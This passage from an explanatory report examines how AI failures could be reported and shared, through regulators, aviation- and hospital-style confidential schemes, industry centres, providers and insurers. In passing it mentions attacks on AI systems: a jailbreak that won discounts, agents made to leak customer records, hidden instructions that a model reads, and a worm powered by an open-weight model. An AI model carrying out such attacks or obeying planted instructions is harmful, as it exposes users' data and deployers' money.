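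Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. In the criminal settlement, however, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, very little for General Motors. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The collision alone might have caused some of these losses, so nobody can say how much the omission added.

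The order produced a signed account that investigators could compare with the video, and it made the omission punishable, even though it did not make Cruise candid. This check depended on a recording, whereas an authority that received a vague report about a hiring tool or a chatbot would need the logs to find out what was missing. The deployer or provider might have deleted them by then.

### Proposals for broader reporting

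AI has no single equivalent of a crash, so proposals for reporting AI incidents usually combine several kinds of reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends requiring companies to report certain incidents, letting them report others voluntarily, and letting members of the public report what they have experienced. Every report would include the same minimum details so that analysts could combine the reports, and an independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

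Their evidence comes from other industries. American healthcare relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. In transport, investigation boards look for root causes and use them to make safety recommendations. Each reporting channel might catch a different failure here too. The employer would have to report its biased hiring tool, the furniture retailer could report the gift-card fault voluntarily, and an underpaid customer could report a missing $12.

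In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical US industries and also favour collecting reports from several groups. They cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% were reported to the aviation regulator. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that someone else had filed. An AI provider and its customers could similarly complement each other.

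In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) make a stronger case for including deployers. They criticise the RAISE Act for defining its scope by the money and computing power used to train a model. They think a system's autonomy, setting and tools are better indicators of risk. For example, a modest model with access to a company's payments can do more harm than a powerful one that only drafts emails.

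Matias and Zhang also point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the retailer's software company used one, the model's developer would not see the conversations and could not report a failure. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. An attack like this would probably go unreported under a law that relied on frontier developers to notice incidents, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

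GovAI's brief is about frontier developers, but most of its seven recommendations would suit deployers as well:

- Include near misses.
- Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Test safe harbours, which promise reporters some legal protection in return for early candour.
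- Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The rule on preserving data would address the weakness the Cruise case exposed, because an authority could check a company's account against the original evidence. Tracing actions to agents matters when several companies' agents use the same website or database and the victim can't tell whose agent caused the damage. The last recommendation is probably the most valuable for ordinary deployers, because it is the only one that directly requires anyone to share what they have learned.

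### Cost, overload and lawsuits

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025) that broad reporting requirements would be cumbersome for developers and deployers and might collect a lot of useless information. Thierer would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

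Mandatory reporting can produce more reports than anyone has time to read. Suppose a law made 20,000 deployers report every AI error that cost a customer money, and each filed 50 reports a year. At ten minutes each, reading those million reports would take about 167,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 100 people for a year. Most would be repeats, such as 400 separate reports of the gift-card fault.

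Deployers could instead file one report per fault, stating how many people it affected and how much the system was used. If each deployer found three faults a year, the authority would receive 60,000 reports, which about six people could read. The reports would also give the authority the figures it needed to calculate rates. Thierer's narrower alternative would take even less work, but California's experience shows the risk of setting the reporting threshold so high that officials receive no report of an incident they would want to understand.

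Thierer also worries that reports would invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, replied that a well-designed system would reduce the legal risk. A company that took part, learned from others' incidents and made improvements would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. As with internal failure reports, this would help only companies that then fix the fault.

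Jeanmarie's group would require reports only of high-consequence events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and leave near misses and operational failures to voluntary reporting. That would spare small deployers most of the burden, but they would still have the same incentives not to share most of what they learn.

### Reports that nobody passes on

A legal duty to report solves the free-rider problem only if other companies receive the lessons. In the earlier example of 20 shops, a report cost $6,000 to write and was worth $1,000 to each shop. If every shop has to write one and the authority shares them all, each shop receives $20,000 in value and is $14,000 better off. If the authority doesn't share them, each shop still spends $6,000 but benefits only from its own report, so it loses $5,000.

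European AI law is closer to the second case. GovAI notes that the EU's regime for frontier models doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. Under Article 73, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and the Commission. The authorities may act on the reports, but the article doesn't require them to publish anything.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity rules have required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with the first warning due within 24 hours. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that the national team that receives a report passes it on to teams in the other countries where the product is available. The national team can delay this only in exceptional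 circumstances. The report does not necessarily reach the companies that use the product.

An AI authority could publish a warning that explains how a failure happened without naming the company. It might use the employer's report, for example, to suggest a test for hiring tools. Its staff would have to understand the fault well enough to write the warning, which is a reason to ask for fewer but more detailed reports.

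Wei and Heim see a deeper conflict between learning from failures and holding companies responsible for them. Few of the reporting systems they studied tried to do both, because the two aims usually require opposite designs. If the authority that receives a report can also fine the company, the company's lawyers will want to include little beyond what the form requires. Engineers at other companies would often learn the most from the details the lawyers leave out.

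## Confidential reporting with legal protection

Companies may write more candidly if the people who read their reports can't punish them. A trusted body outside the regulator could receive the reports, remove the names and publish the lessons. Reporters would also get a safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will use a report against them if it meets the stated conditions. American aviation has had a system like this since 1976, and in 2005 Congress created a different version for healthcare.

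### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that the other airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for sharing the details with pilots at other airlines.

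In April 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme. It concluded that people would report more freely to another organisation, and that August it agreed that NASA would handle the reports. NASA studies aviation but doesn't license or punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

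### What happens to a pilot's report

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) contains the rules that would apply if a pilot misread an instruction and flew 500 feet below the assigned altitude.

1. The pilot fills in a form on paper or online. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can do the same, as can anyone else. Companies can also forward copies from their internal reporting systems.
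2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it.
3. Otherwise, NASA may contact the pilot for more details. It then stamps the date on the strip that identifies the pilot and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. An analyst deletes anything else that could identify the people involved but keeps the details of what happened.
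5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can act on it. It also publishes lessons in a newsletter and puts the most relevant reports in a public database.

The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, and active or retired pilots. NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, to take action against the pilot, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Second, if the FAA hears about the mistake from someone else, such as a controller, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This waiver has four conditions:

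- The mistake was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the mistake, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who reports on day 12 loses the waiver, but the FAA still can't use the report as evidence.

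The pilots' association AOPA notes in *NASA ASRS reports* that pilots often file reports to get the waiver of penalties. The FAA therefore gives up some penalties, including many it would never have imposed, in return for information it might not otherwise get. Since the waiver is useful only if someone else might report the mistake, it probably attracts more reports of rule-breaking that others could have seen than of lapses only the pilot knew about.

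### Evidence that aviation reports improve safety

NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 246 reports. Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts.

NASA credits the reports with contributing to several changes in how crews work, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. The reports also influenced training in how crew members work together. These examples come from NASA's own anniversary newsletter, but they are reasonable evidence that the reports reach people who can change the rules.

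Showing that they have prevented crashes is much harder. Aircraft, navigation and training all improved over the same 50 years, and there is no version of American aviation without ASRS to compare against. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The crash of Flight 514 shows why a warning could be valuable, but even a good system would have had only six weeks to get the warning to the crew.

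As with the AI incident databases, the number of reports doesn't measure safety. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and warns that these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction.

A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers a related programme whose monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The review suggests several explanations, including the season, better safety and fewer people reporting.

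### Patient Safety Organizations

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It attributed most errors to faulty systems rather than reckless staff. But hospitals were reluctant to discuss errors with each other, because patients suing for malpractice could use what the hospitals wrote.

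Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital collects reports internally and sends them to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), which the federal health department has certified to analyse them. The PSO gives the hospital advice and contributes data to a national network of databases.

The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes reports, analyses and spoken statements that the hospital prepared for a PSO, sent to it, and could use to improve care. The term excludes patients' medical records, billing information and anything the hospital collects separately from its safety system.

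A patient who sues can't obtain this material or use it as evidence. A criminal court can, but only if a judge first examines it privately and finds that it contains important evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere. Sharing a document can waive ordinary legal privilege, but hospitals can share patient safety work product in the ways the Act allows without losing protection.

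ASRS mainly protects individuals from a regulator's penalties, while the 2005 Act protects an organisation's documents in court. The Act's protection is closer to what most AI deployers' lawyers would want.

*Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), a Kentucky Supreme Court decision, describes how the University of Kentucky's hospital submitted its reports. Staff entered each incident in a web form with the date, the location, the people affected and a description. The software sent the reports to the PSO every 45 days and let participating hospitals compare their figures. The PSO belonged to an alliance of 116 academic medical centres and 260 affiliated hospitals.

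Many hospitals take part in such schemes. In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a PSO, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. The volume of reports is also large. *NPSD Data Spotlights*, from AHRQ, the federal agency that runs the national databases, describes an analysis of 57,234 reports from July 2024 to June 2025. These were only a sample of the reports that didn't fit any common type of event.

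### Documents with a second purpose

Hospitals and patients have repeatedly gone to court over documents that state law required a hospital to keep and that the hospital also sent, or planned to send, to its PSO. The table shows how courts in Kentucky and Florida decided four of these cases.

| Document | Why the hospital had it, according to the court | Did the PSO receive it? | Could the hospital withhold it? |
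|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's report on a death during surgery (Kentucky, 2014) | State rules required incident reports | Yes | No |
| Reports on unusual events (Florida, 2017) | State law required such records | No | No |
| Report on a newborn's care (Florida, 2022) | For the PSO only | Yes | Yes |
| Eight-page report on a patient's fall (Kentucky, 2025) | State rules required the hospital to track incidents | Yes | No |
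| 40-page analysis of the same fall (Kentucky, 2025) | For the PSO | Yes | Yes |

In *Tibbs*, the nurse's report existed only in the hospital's safety system. The lead opinion held that a hospital can't make a legally required report secret by storing it there. The dissenting judges agreed that the patient's family should get the information, but thought it should come from the hospital's ordinary records. They feared hospitals would participate less if judges could search the safety system. According to the law firm Horty Springer's *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), the same court later retreated from the narrow interpretation in *Tibbs*.

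In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), a woman's family blamed the hospital for her severe neurological injury. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of "any adverse medical incident", and the state's Supreme Court ruled that the federal Act did not override that right. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, a hospital can't shield documents by choosing where to put them.

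The hospital asked the US Supreme Court to overturn the decision. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017), Southern Baptist argued that few hospitals would write self-critical analyses if a court could order them to hand over the analyses. The prediction is plausible, but it came from a party to the lawsuit. The Court declined to take the case, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2017).

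In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (2022), Florida's First District Court of Appeal held that the hospital could withhold the report on the newborn because it had sent the report to its patient safety organization (PSO) and state law hadn't required it. The court asked the state's Supreme Court to consider the question.

These cases show that mandatory reporting can conflict with protected reporting. If a state made hospitals record every AI error, patients who sued could probably obtain those records. Hospitals might then write as little as possible in them and save their frank explanations for separate, protected analyses. This may be acceptable, since the required records could give patients and officials the basic facts while the protected analyses helped other hospitals.

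### Reporting AI failures in healthcare

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published guidance for them with the Coalition for Health AI (2025), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. One of the seven elements of *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* is "voluntary, blinded reporting" of AI safety events. "Blinded" means that the reports don't identify the hospital or its patients.

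Under the guidance, hospitals should treat harm and near misses involving AI like other patient safety events. Its examples are unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a big drop in performance after an update. Staff would first record the event in the hospital's existing incident system. The hospital would then send the details, with names removed, to an independent organisation, such as a PSO, that can share lessons with others. If the AI system is a regulated medical device, the hospital should also report the event through Food and Drug Administration (FDA) channels.

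For example, a report that mentioned the Epic sepsis model and the timing of its alerts would let a PSO look for the same pattern at other hospitals. The PSO could then publish a warning without naming any hospital.

None of this is compulsory. The Joint Commission and the coalition planned to follow the guidance with playbooks and a voluntary certification based on them. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* reported that a playbook was due by the end of 2025. Certification could give hospitals a reason to set up a reporting process, but people may still not use it.

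Hospital staff have filed a few reports about AI. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report safety events to a state system, which is not a PSO. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) analysed the 326,672 reports for that year. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), the state agency that collects the reports, found very few that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. In *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, an interview with the Betsy Lehman Center, the agency's data director said reports involving AI more often described it as helping to identify a safety event.

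Few reports may involve AI because it causes few problems in Pennsylvania's hospitals, but the agency suggests that staff may not know a device uses AI or may not realise that AI contributed to an event. Analysts can also miss the connection if the report doesn't mention AI or name the product.

MedStar, a US hospital group, lets staff mark a safety report as involving AI. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, MedStar's Raj Ratwani called this "a weak solution" because users often attribute an AI problem to something else. Confidentiality can't fix this, since a nurse who doesn't suspect the software has no reason to report it.

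Hospitals do seem to have AI errors to report. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey of 124 hospital quality and safety leaders by ECRI, a patient safety non-profit. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. The survey was small, and respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject.

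In August 2026 ECRI invited hospitals to report AI errors and near misses to a confidential network that it has run for medical technology since 1972. ECRI's engineers investigate each report, contact the hospital and issue alerts about wider hazards. The network operates alongside ECRI's patient safety organization (PSO), so a hospital's lawyers would need to check whether the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 covers a report sent to the network.

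So far, hospitals that have tried to collect reports about AI seem to have learned more about why staff miss AI's role than about how particular products fail. A useful next step would be for AI software to add its name and version automatically to a safety report whenever it was involved in the patient's care.

### Pilots and a bank's AI team

Pilots have a personal reason to report, because they can lose their licence over a mistake. An engineer on a bank's AI team has no such licence, and the bank would pay any fine. If the engineer reported a failure without permission, the bank might fire them for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator's promise to treat the bank leniently would do little to protect them. The bank would have to make the report itself or agree in advance to let its staff do so. In NASA's reporting system for railways, each rail company must sign an agreement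 before NASA can collect reports.

The FAA can offer pilots a waiver because it controls the penalty. A bank whose credit model wrongly refuses loans may face several regulators and lawsuits from the borrowers, and no single agency could promise it protection from all of them. The ASRS waiver doesn't stop private lawsuits against pilots either. The 2005 Act is a better model because it limits what plaintiffs can use as evidence, but it covers only healthcare providers, so banks and furniture retailers would need a new law.

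Pilots also share the same airports and airspace, so a warning about a confusing approach to Dulles is useful to every crew that flies there. Similarly, if two banks use the same provider's model, Bank A's discovery about words in the payment reference field would immediately help Bank B. A report about a fault in software that one bank wrote for itself would help few others. An AI reporting system could concentrate on widely used models and products, where each report would help the most deployers.

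People will report mistakes without being in danger themselves if they have other reasons to do so. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers work on the ground, and they sent NASA 759 reports in February 2026, about 9% of the total. They may still be less willing to report than pilots, whose willingness people sometimes explain by their being on the plane. The figures can't settle this because they don't show how many ground workers there are or how many mistakes they make. The bank's AI team also faces no physical danger from its mistakes, since the borrower bears most of the harm from a bad loan decision.

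Legal protection can't get people to report a failure that nobody has noticed, such as underpaid refunds that an accountant hasn't yet found. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude can usually find out from the instruments or a controller, but a bank may never learn that it refused a good borrower, because it won't see whether that person would have repaid the loan.

De-identification may also be harder for AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have made a particular mistake, so removing a name and a flight number is often enough. But if a report describes a robotaxi blocking a fire engine in San Francisco, readers can narrow the operator down to a few companies. The analyst could delete the city and date, but other operators might need to know the street layout. A report about a language model usually needs to name the model version, which identifies the provider even if the deployer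 is anonymous.

A reporting body for AI would also need analysts who understand the systems and have deployers' trust. Many of NASA's analysts have done the same jobs as the people who send it reports. An AI body could hire former bank and hospital engineers, but it would have to keep them independent of the providers whose products they assess.

The aviation model therefore fits some deployers better than others. Hospitals already have legal protection and organisations to receive their reports. Robotaxi operators resemble airlines in many ways, but there are too few for anonymity to work well. A bank's AI team lacks most of what makes the system work for pilots, although it may use the same model as other banks.

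### What victims can still find out

Protecting reports can also hide harm from the people who suffered it. A bank might wrongly refuse someone a loan, for example, and explain the error only in a confidential report that the borrower can't see. Worried about secrecy in hospitals, Florida's voters approved a right of access to incident records in 2004, with more than 80% in favour.

Supporters of protection usually reply that it covers the report, not the underlying facts. In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), the Supreme Court of Kentucky let a hospital withhold its whole 40-page analysis of a patient's fall, including the factual parts. But the court said that the patient, Marietta Jones, could seek the facts through other documents, written questions and sworn interviews. Supporters can also argue that Jones lost nothing, because the hospital might never have written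 the analysis without protection. That argument applies only to hospitals that would not have investigated otherwise, and some would have.

Jones's case also shows the limits of this reply. She broke her hip but was too ill at the time to remember the fall, and the trial court found that her medical records didn't explain where or how it happened. She could get the eight-page incident report only because the state required the hospital to track incidents. Without that report, she would have relied heavily on the memory of the caregiver who was with her.

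A victim of an AI failure could be in a worse position. A borrower who is refused a loan may not know that a model made the decision, and so may never ask a court for the facts. If they sue a year later, the logs may be gone, and nobody can question the model about why it refused them. The protected report might then be the only good account left.

ASRS avoids much of this problem by excluding accidents, so its protection applies mainly when nobody was hurt. An AI scheme could similarly offer its strongest protection for near misses. The safe harbours that GovAI proposes testing could also set conditions for cases of actual harm. To qualify, a deployer might have to preserve the logs and tell the people affected that an AI system was involved. Florida already requires hospitals to have a system for telling patients when they have been the subject of an adverse incident.

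## Sharing through industry groups, AI providers and insurers

Banks and shops have no equivalent of the patient safety organisations that protect hospitals' reports. But industry groups, AI providers and insurers could pass on what a deployer has learned without naming the deployer.

| | Industry group | AI provider | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Warnings that members choose to send | Customers' fault reports, and often usage data | Applications, claims and investigators' findings |
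| What it gives back | Anonymised warnings from other members | A repair, often for every customer | Money, advice and cheaper cover for careful customers |
| Who pays | Members, sometimes with government help | The provider, out of customers' fees | Policyholders, through their premiums |
| Main weakness | It deals mostly with attacks, and members can read without contributing | It has little reason to tell anyone else | It rarely hears about losses too small to claim for |

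### How an information-sharing centre works

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a group through which companies in one industry warn each other about threats, mainly cyberattacks. The US government began encouraging industries to set them up in 1998, and the financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, opened the next year. Members usually pay an annual fee that depends on their size. The centre for US state and local governments relied on federal money until September 2025 and now charges its members too.

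Suppose Bank A tells FS-ISAC which words in a payment's reference field make its fraud model misclassify payments. The bank can leave its name off the report. FS-ISAC's analysts check the report, compare it with others and send members a warning, with a colour code for how far they may pass it on. Under the usual scheme, the Traffic Light Protocol, a red warning is only for the people who receive it. Members can share an amber warning with colleagues and clients who need to know, a green one with others in their field, and one marked "clear" with anyone.

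Bank B could then install a filter the same day without admitting to a competitor that it had no defence. The centre can't recall a leaked warning, so the system depends on members respecting the colour codes that limit sharing.

Members also receive warnings whether or not they contribute any, which is the free-rider problem that Gordon and colleagues modelled. In 2018, for example, the trade news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing to a US government exchange for cyber threat data, while about 190 received the data. Between 2020 and 2022 the number of threat indicators shared through the exchange fell by 93%, partly because one major contributor had stopped. Companies may contribute more to an industry centre, where they know the other members. But if a centre depends on a few active members, its warnings will mostly cover those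 members' problems.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to make companies less nervous about sharing. It covers "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures", as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* calls them. The suspicious payment references would probably count as indicators, and Bank A's filter as a defensive measure.

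The Act protects companies from antitrust claims and lawsuits over sharing. It also limits how regulators can use the information, as Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) explains. A company that gives the government part of a privileged report doesn't waive the privilege. But the Act protects only the sharing, so a customer who lost money could still sue Bank A over its weak fraud checks.

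In February 2026 Congress renewed the lapsed Act retroactively to its original expiry date in September 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had shared information during the gaps were therefore protected, but they couldn't have known this at the time. They face the same uncertainty when the current extension ends on 11 December.

It is unclear how much the protection matters in practice. In Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026), the technology chief of a security company says some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse, but Computer Weekly judged that the lapse had little effect on sharing. Neither source gives figures. If most companies did keep sharing, they may have feared lawsuits less than their lobbying suggests, or they may have expected Congress to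 renew the Act.

### MITRE's scheme and the planned AI centre

MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue of software flaws, launched an AI Incident Sharing scheme in October 2024. Deployers were involved from the start. ExecutiveBiz lists Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and the hospital group HCA Healthcare among the collaborators, along with FS-ISAC.

Anyone can submit an incident to MITRE, which then considers the submitter's organisation for membership. Members receive anonymised data about other organisations' incidents. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes this as an exchange of an incident for membership. This discourages free-riding better than a fee would, because a company has to contribute an incident to join, but it may never contribute again. A company that has never noticed a failure has no incident to submit, although it may need the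 warnings most.

In May 2025, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) still included incident sharing in its AI security project. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures and found MITRE's form online in July 2025. This doesn't show how many incidents companies have submitted or whether members have prevented any failures as a result.

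MITRE's scheme may accept failures that involve no attack, but it isn't designed for them. *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative* (Lawinski, 2024) gives its scope as "threats, attacks, and accidents". Longpre and colleagues classify its form as open to all incidents, but describe its main focus as attacks on AI systems. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), from the same MITRE centre, lists the attacker among the main things to record and bases its data format on one for describing cyber threats.

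The furniture retailer could probably report that its assistant kept quoting the old return period. But it would have to fill in at least 15 of the form's 53 fields, and the security teams that received the report would have little use for it.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI-ISAC for critical infrastructure, so it might help a bank but not a furniture shop. Trout and colleagues concluded in July 2026, partly from public-records requests, that work on the centre appeared to have stalled. The delay doesn't seem to reflect a lack of interest among specialists, since the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident sharing among the ten most cost-effective ways to improve AI security.

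### Reporting a fault to the provider

A provider can often fix a fault that an industry group could only warn its members about. In 2025 security researchers found a way to make Salesforce's Agentforce agents leak customer records. Trout and colleagues note that the flaw affected all Agentforce agents. Salesforce dealt with it by restricting the web addresses agents could send data to, so its customers didn't each have to read a warning and work out their own defence.

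A deployer first has to get its report to someone who will act on it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They found that 36% had no reporting channel, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI risks. The policies that did so usually accepted reports of these problems:

- ways to copy a model by querying it (90%)
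- instructions hidden in text that the model reads (71%)

They seldom accepted these:

- jailbreaks (27%)
- hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model makes up (17%)

Most of the policies would therefore exclude the retailer's discount jailbreak. Makers of generative AI apps, such as the retailer's software company, typically had policies that didn't mention AI.

These figures probably overstate the problem for deployers, because the policies are mainly for outside security researchers. A paying customer can call the provider's support desk, but support staff may solve that customer's problem without telling the engineers who could check whether others have it too.

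The reporting forms also differ a lot. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's security form had seven fields, compared with MITRE's 53, and that only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Developers told them they need to know the model version, how the user reached the model and where the user was in order to repair a fault. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for these details. Someone who found the same fault in three companies' models would have to fill in three different forms.

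The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when competing models might have the same weakness. Some sharing may happen privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement doesn't include deployers, and it covers security rather than everyday errors.

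A provider has a commercial reason to repair a fault quietly, because competitors could use an announcement to win over its customers. If Bank A's provider quietly repaired the fault, Bank B's model would stop approving the suspicious transfers. But Bank B wouldn't know that its model had been approving them for months, so it wouldn't check the earlier transfers.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, so that the person who finds a fault can tell everyone affected at once. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Early questions cover whether the fault has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it, and the answers determine which other fields appear. The reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

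Bank A could use the form to tell both its own provider and other companies whose models might make the same mistake, so it would no longer depend on its provider to pass the report on. The researchers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. A simpler form saves staff time but doesn't remove the legal and commercial reasons for staying silent.

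### Why open-weight models break this route

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can look for the fault in its records, change the model for everyone and email its customers. A company that releases an open-weight model can't do any of this for people who run their own copies, and often doesn't know who they are.

Suppose 500 companies download a model, and one of them reports a fault. The developer fixes it in the next version, and 100 of the companies switch to it. The other 400 keep the faulty version, perhaps because they have tuned it on their own data and would have to tune the new one too. A developer may also be unable to reproduce a reported fault, because the deployer's own changes could have caused it.

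Some deployers use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which can update the copy it runs and contact its customers. For deployers that download the model themselves, the download site could put a warning on the model's page, but they would see it only if someone went back to the page after the download. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known download site, has worked on FLARE-AI.

### What insurers could learn

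A company that wants its insurer to pay for a loss has to explain what happened. The insurer can ask for evidence, and it can charge less if the company takes precautions. An industry group usually has neither power over its members.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, sets out a blueprint for AI insurance with eight parts: pooled incident data, research into failures that could hit many customers at once, technical standards, clear policy wording, checks on applicants, pricing, monitoring and claims handling. Several of these depend on each other. Standards would require customers to keep logs, investigators would use the logs to find out why failures happened, and their findings would improve the standards.

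The blueprint's pricing formula, without its adjustments for the type of system, the industry and the danger of many claims at once, is roughly:

premium = cost per failure × chance of failure per use × amount of use ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a year, one in 1,000 goes wrong, and each failure costs $50. The expected loss is $5,000, so an insurer with a 20% margin would charge $6,250. If the retailer halved its error rate by checking refunds against its accounts, the premium would fall to $3,125. In practice, cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for strong security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on safety inspections.

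To use this formula, the insurer has to know how much the customer uses its AI system. Trout and colleagues suggest getting that figure from model providers, much as some car insurers record how far a customer drives. Insurers could then calculate a failure rate, because they would know about both the failures and the amount of use. They would also know what each failure cost, which public databases rarely record.

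The blueprint includes an estimate of AI incidents per unit of use, based on public data. From 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents involving advanced AI models roughly doubled each year, while an index of use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. The researchers warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Insurers' own records could eventually provide a better estimate, as well as separate estimates for refund assistants and medical software.

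Medicine provides the most encouraging precedent. Malpractice insurers gave the American Society of Anesthesiologists confidential access to claims files, and doctors looked for common causes and developed safer practices. The project used closed claims, so its findings couldn't affect ongoing lawsuits. Anaesthetists who adopted the practices got premium reductions of 15–25%. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment also spread during those years, so the project can't account for the whole decline.

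### Why insurers know so little so far

Insurers don't yet have enough AI claims to learn much from. As of March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in older policies that don't mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer might record a chatbot's bad advice as an ordinary professional error, in which case nobody would count it as an AI failure.

Insurers are also removing AI from those policies. Since January 2026, standard forms have let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. State regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed. Excluding AI makes sense if the insurer covers it separately, because AI claims are then easier to count. But a company without separate cover has no reason to tell an insurer about a loss it won't pay for. Specialist AI policies offer limits of up to $50 million, but they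 are expensive and often narrow.

Insurers often keep their claims data to themselves because an insurer that understands a new risk better than its competitors can set better prices. US law already lets insurers pool claims data, so competition is the main obstacle. Big cyber insurers did not set up their own data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, until 2021, more than two decades after the first cyber policies.

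Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have less to gain from keeping AI data to themselves, because the technology changes so fast that the data go out of date within months. This speed also makes insurance claims less useful as warnings, since their lessons can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and standards.

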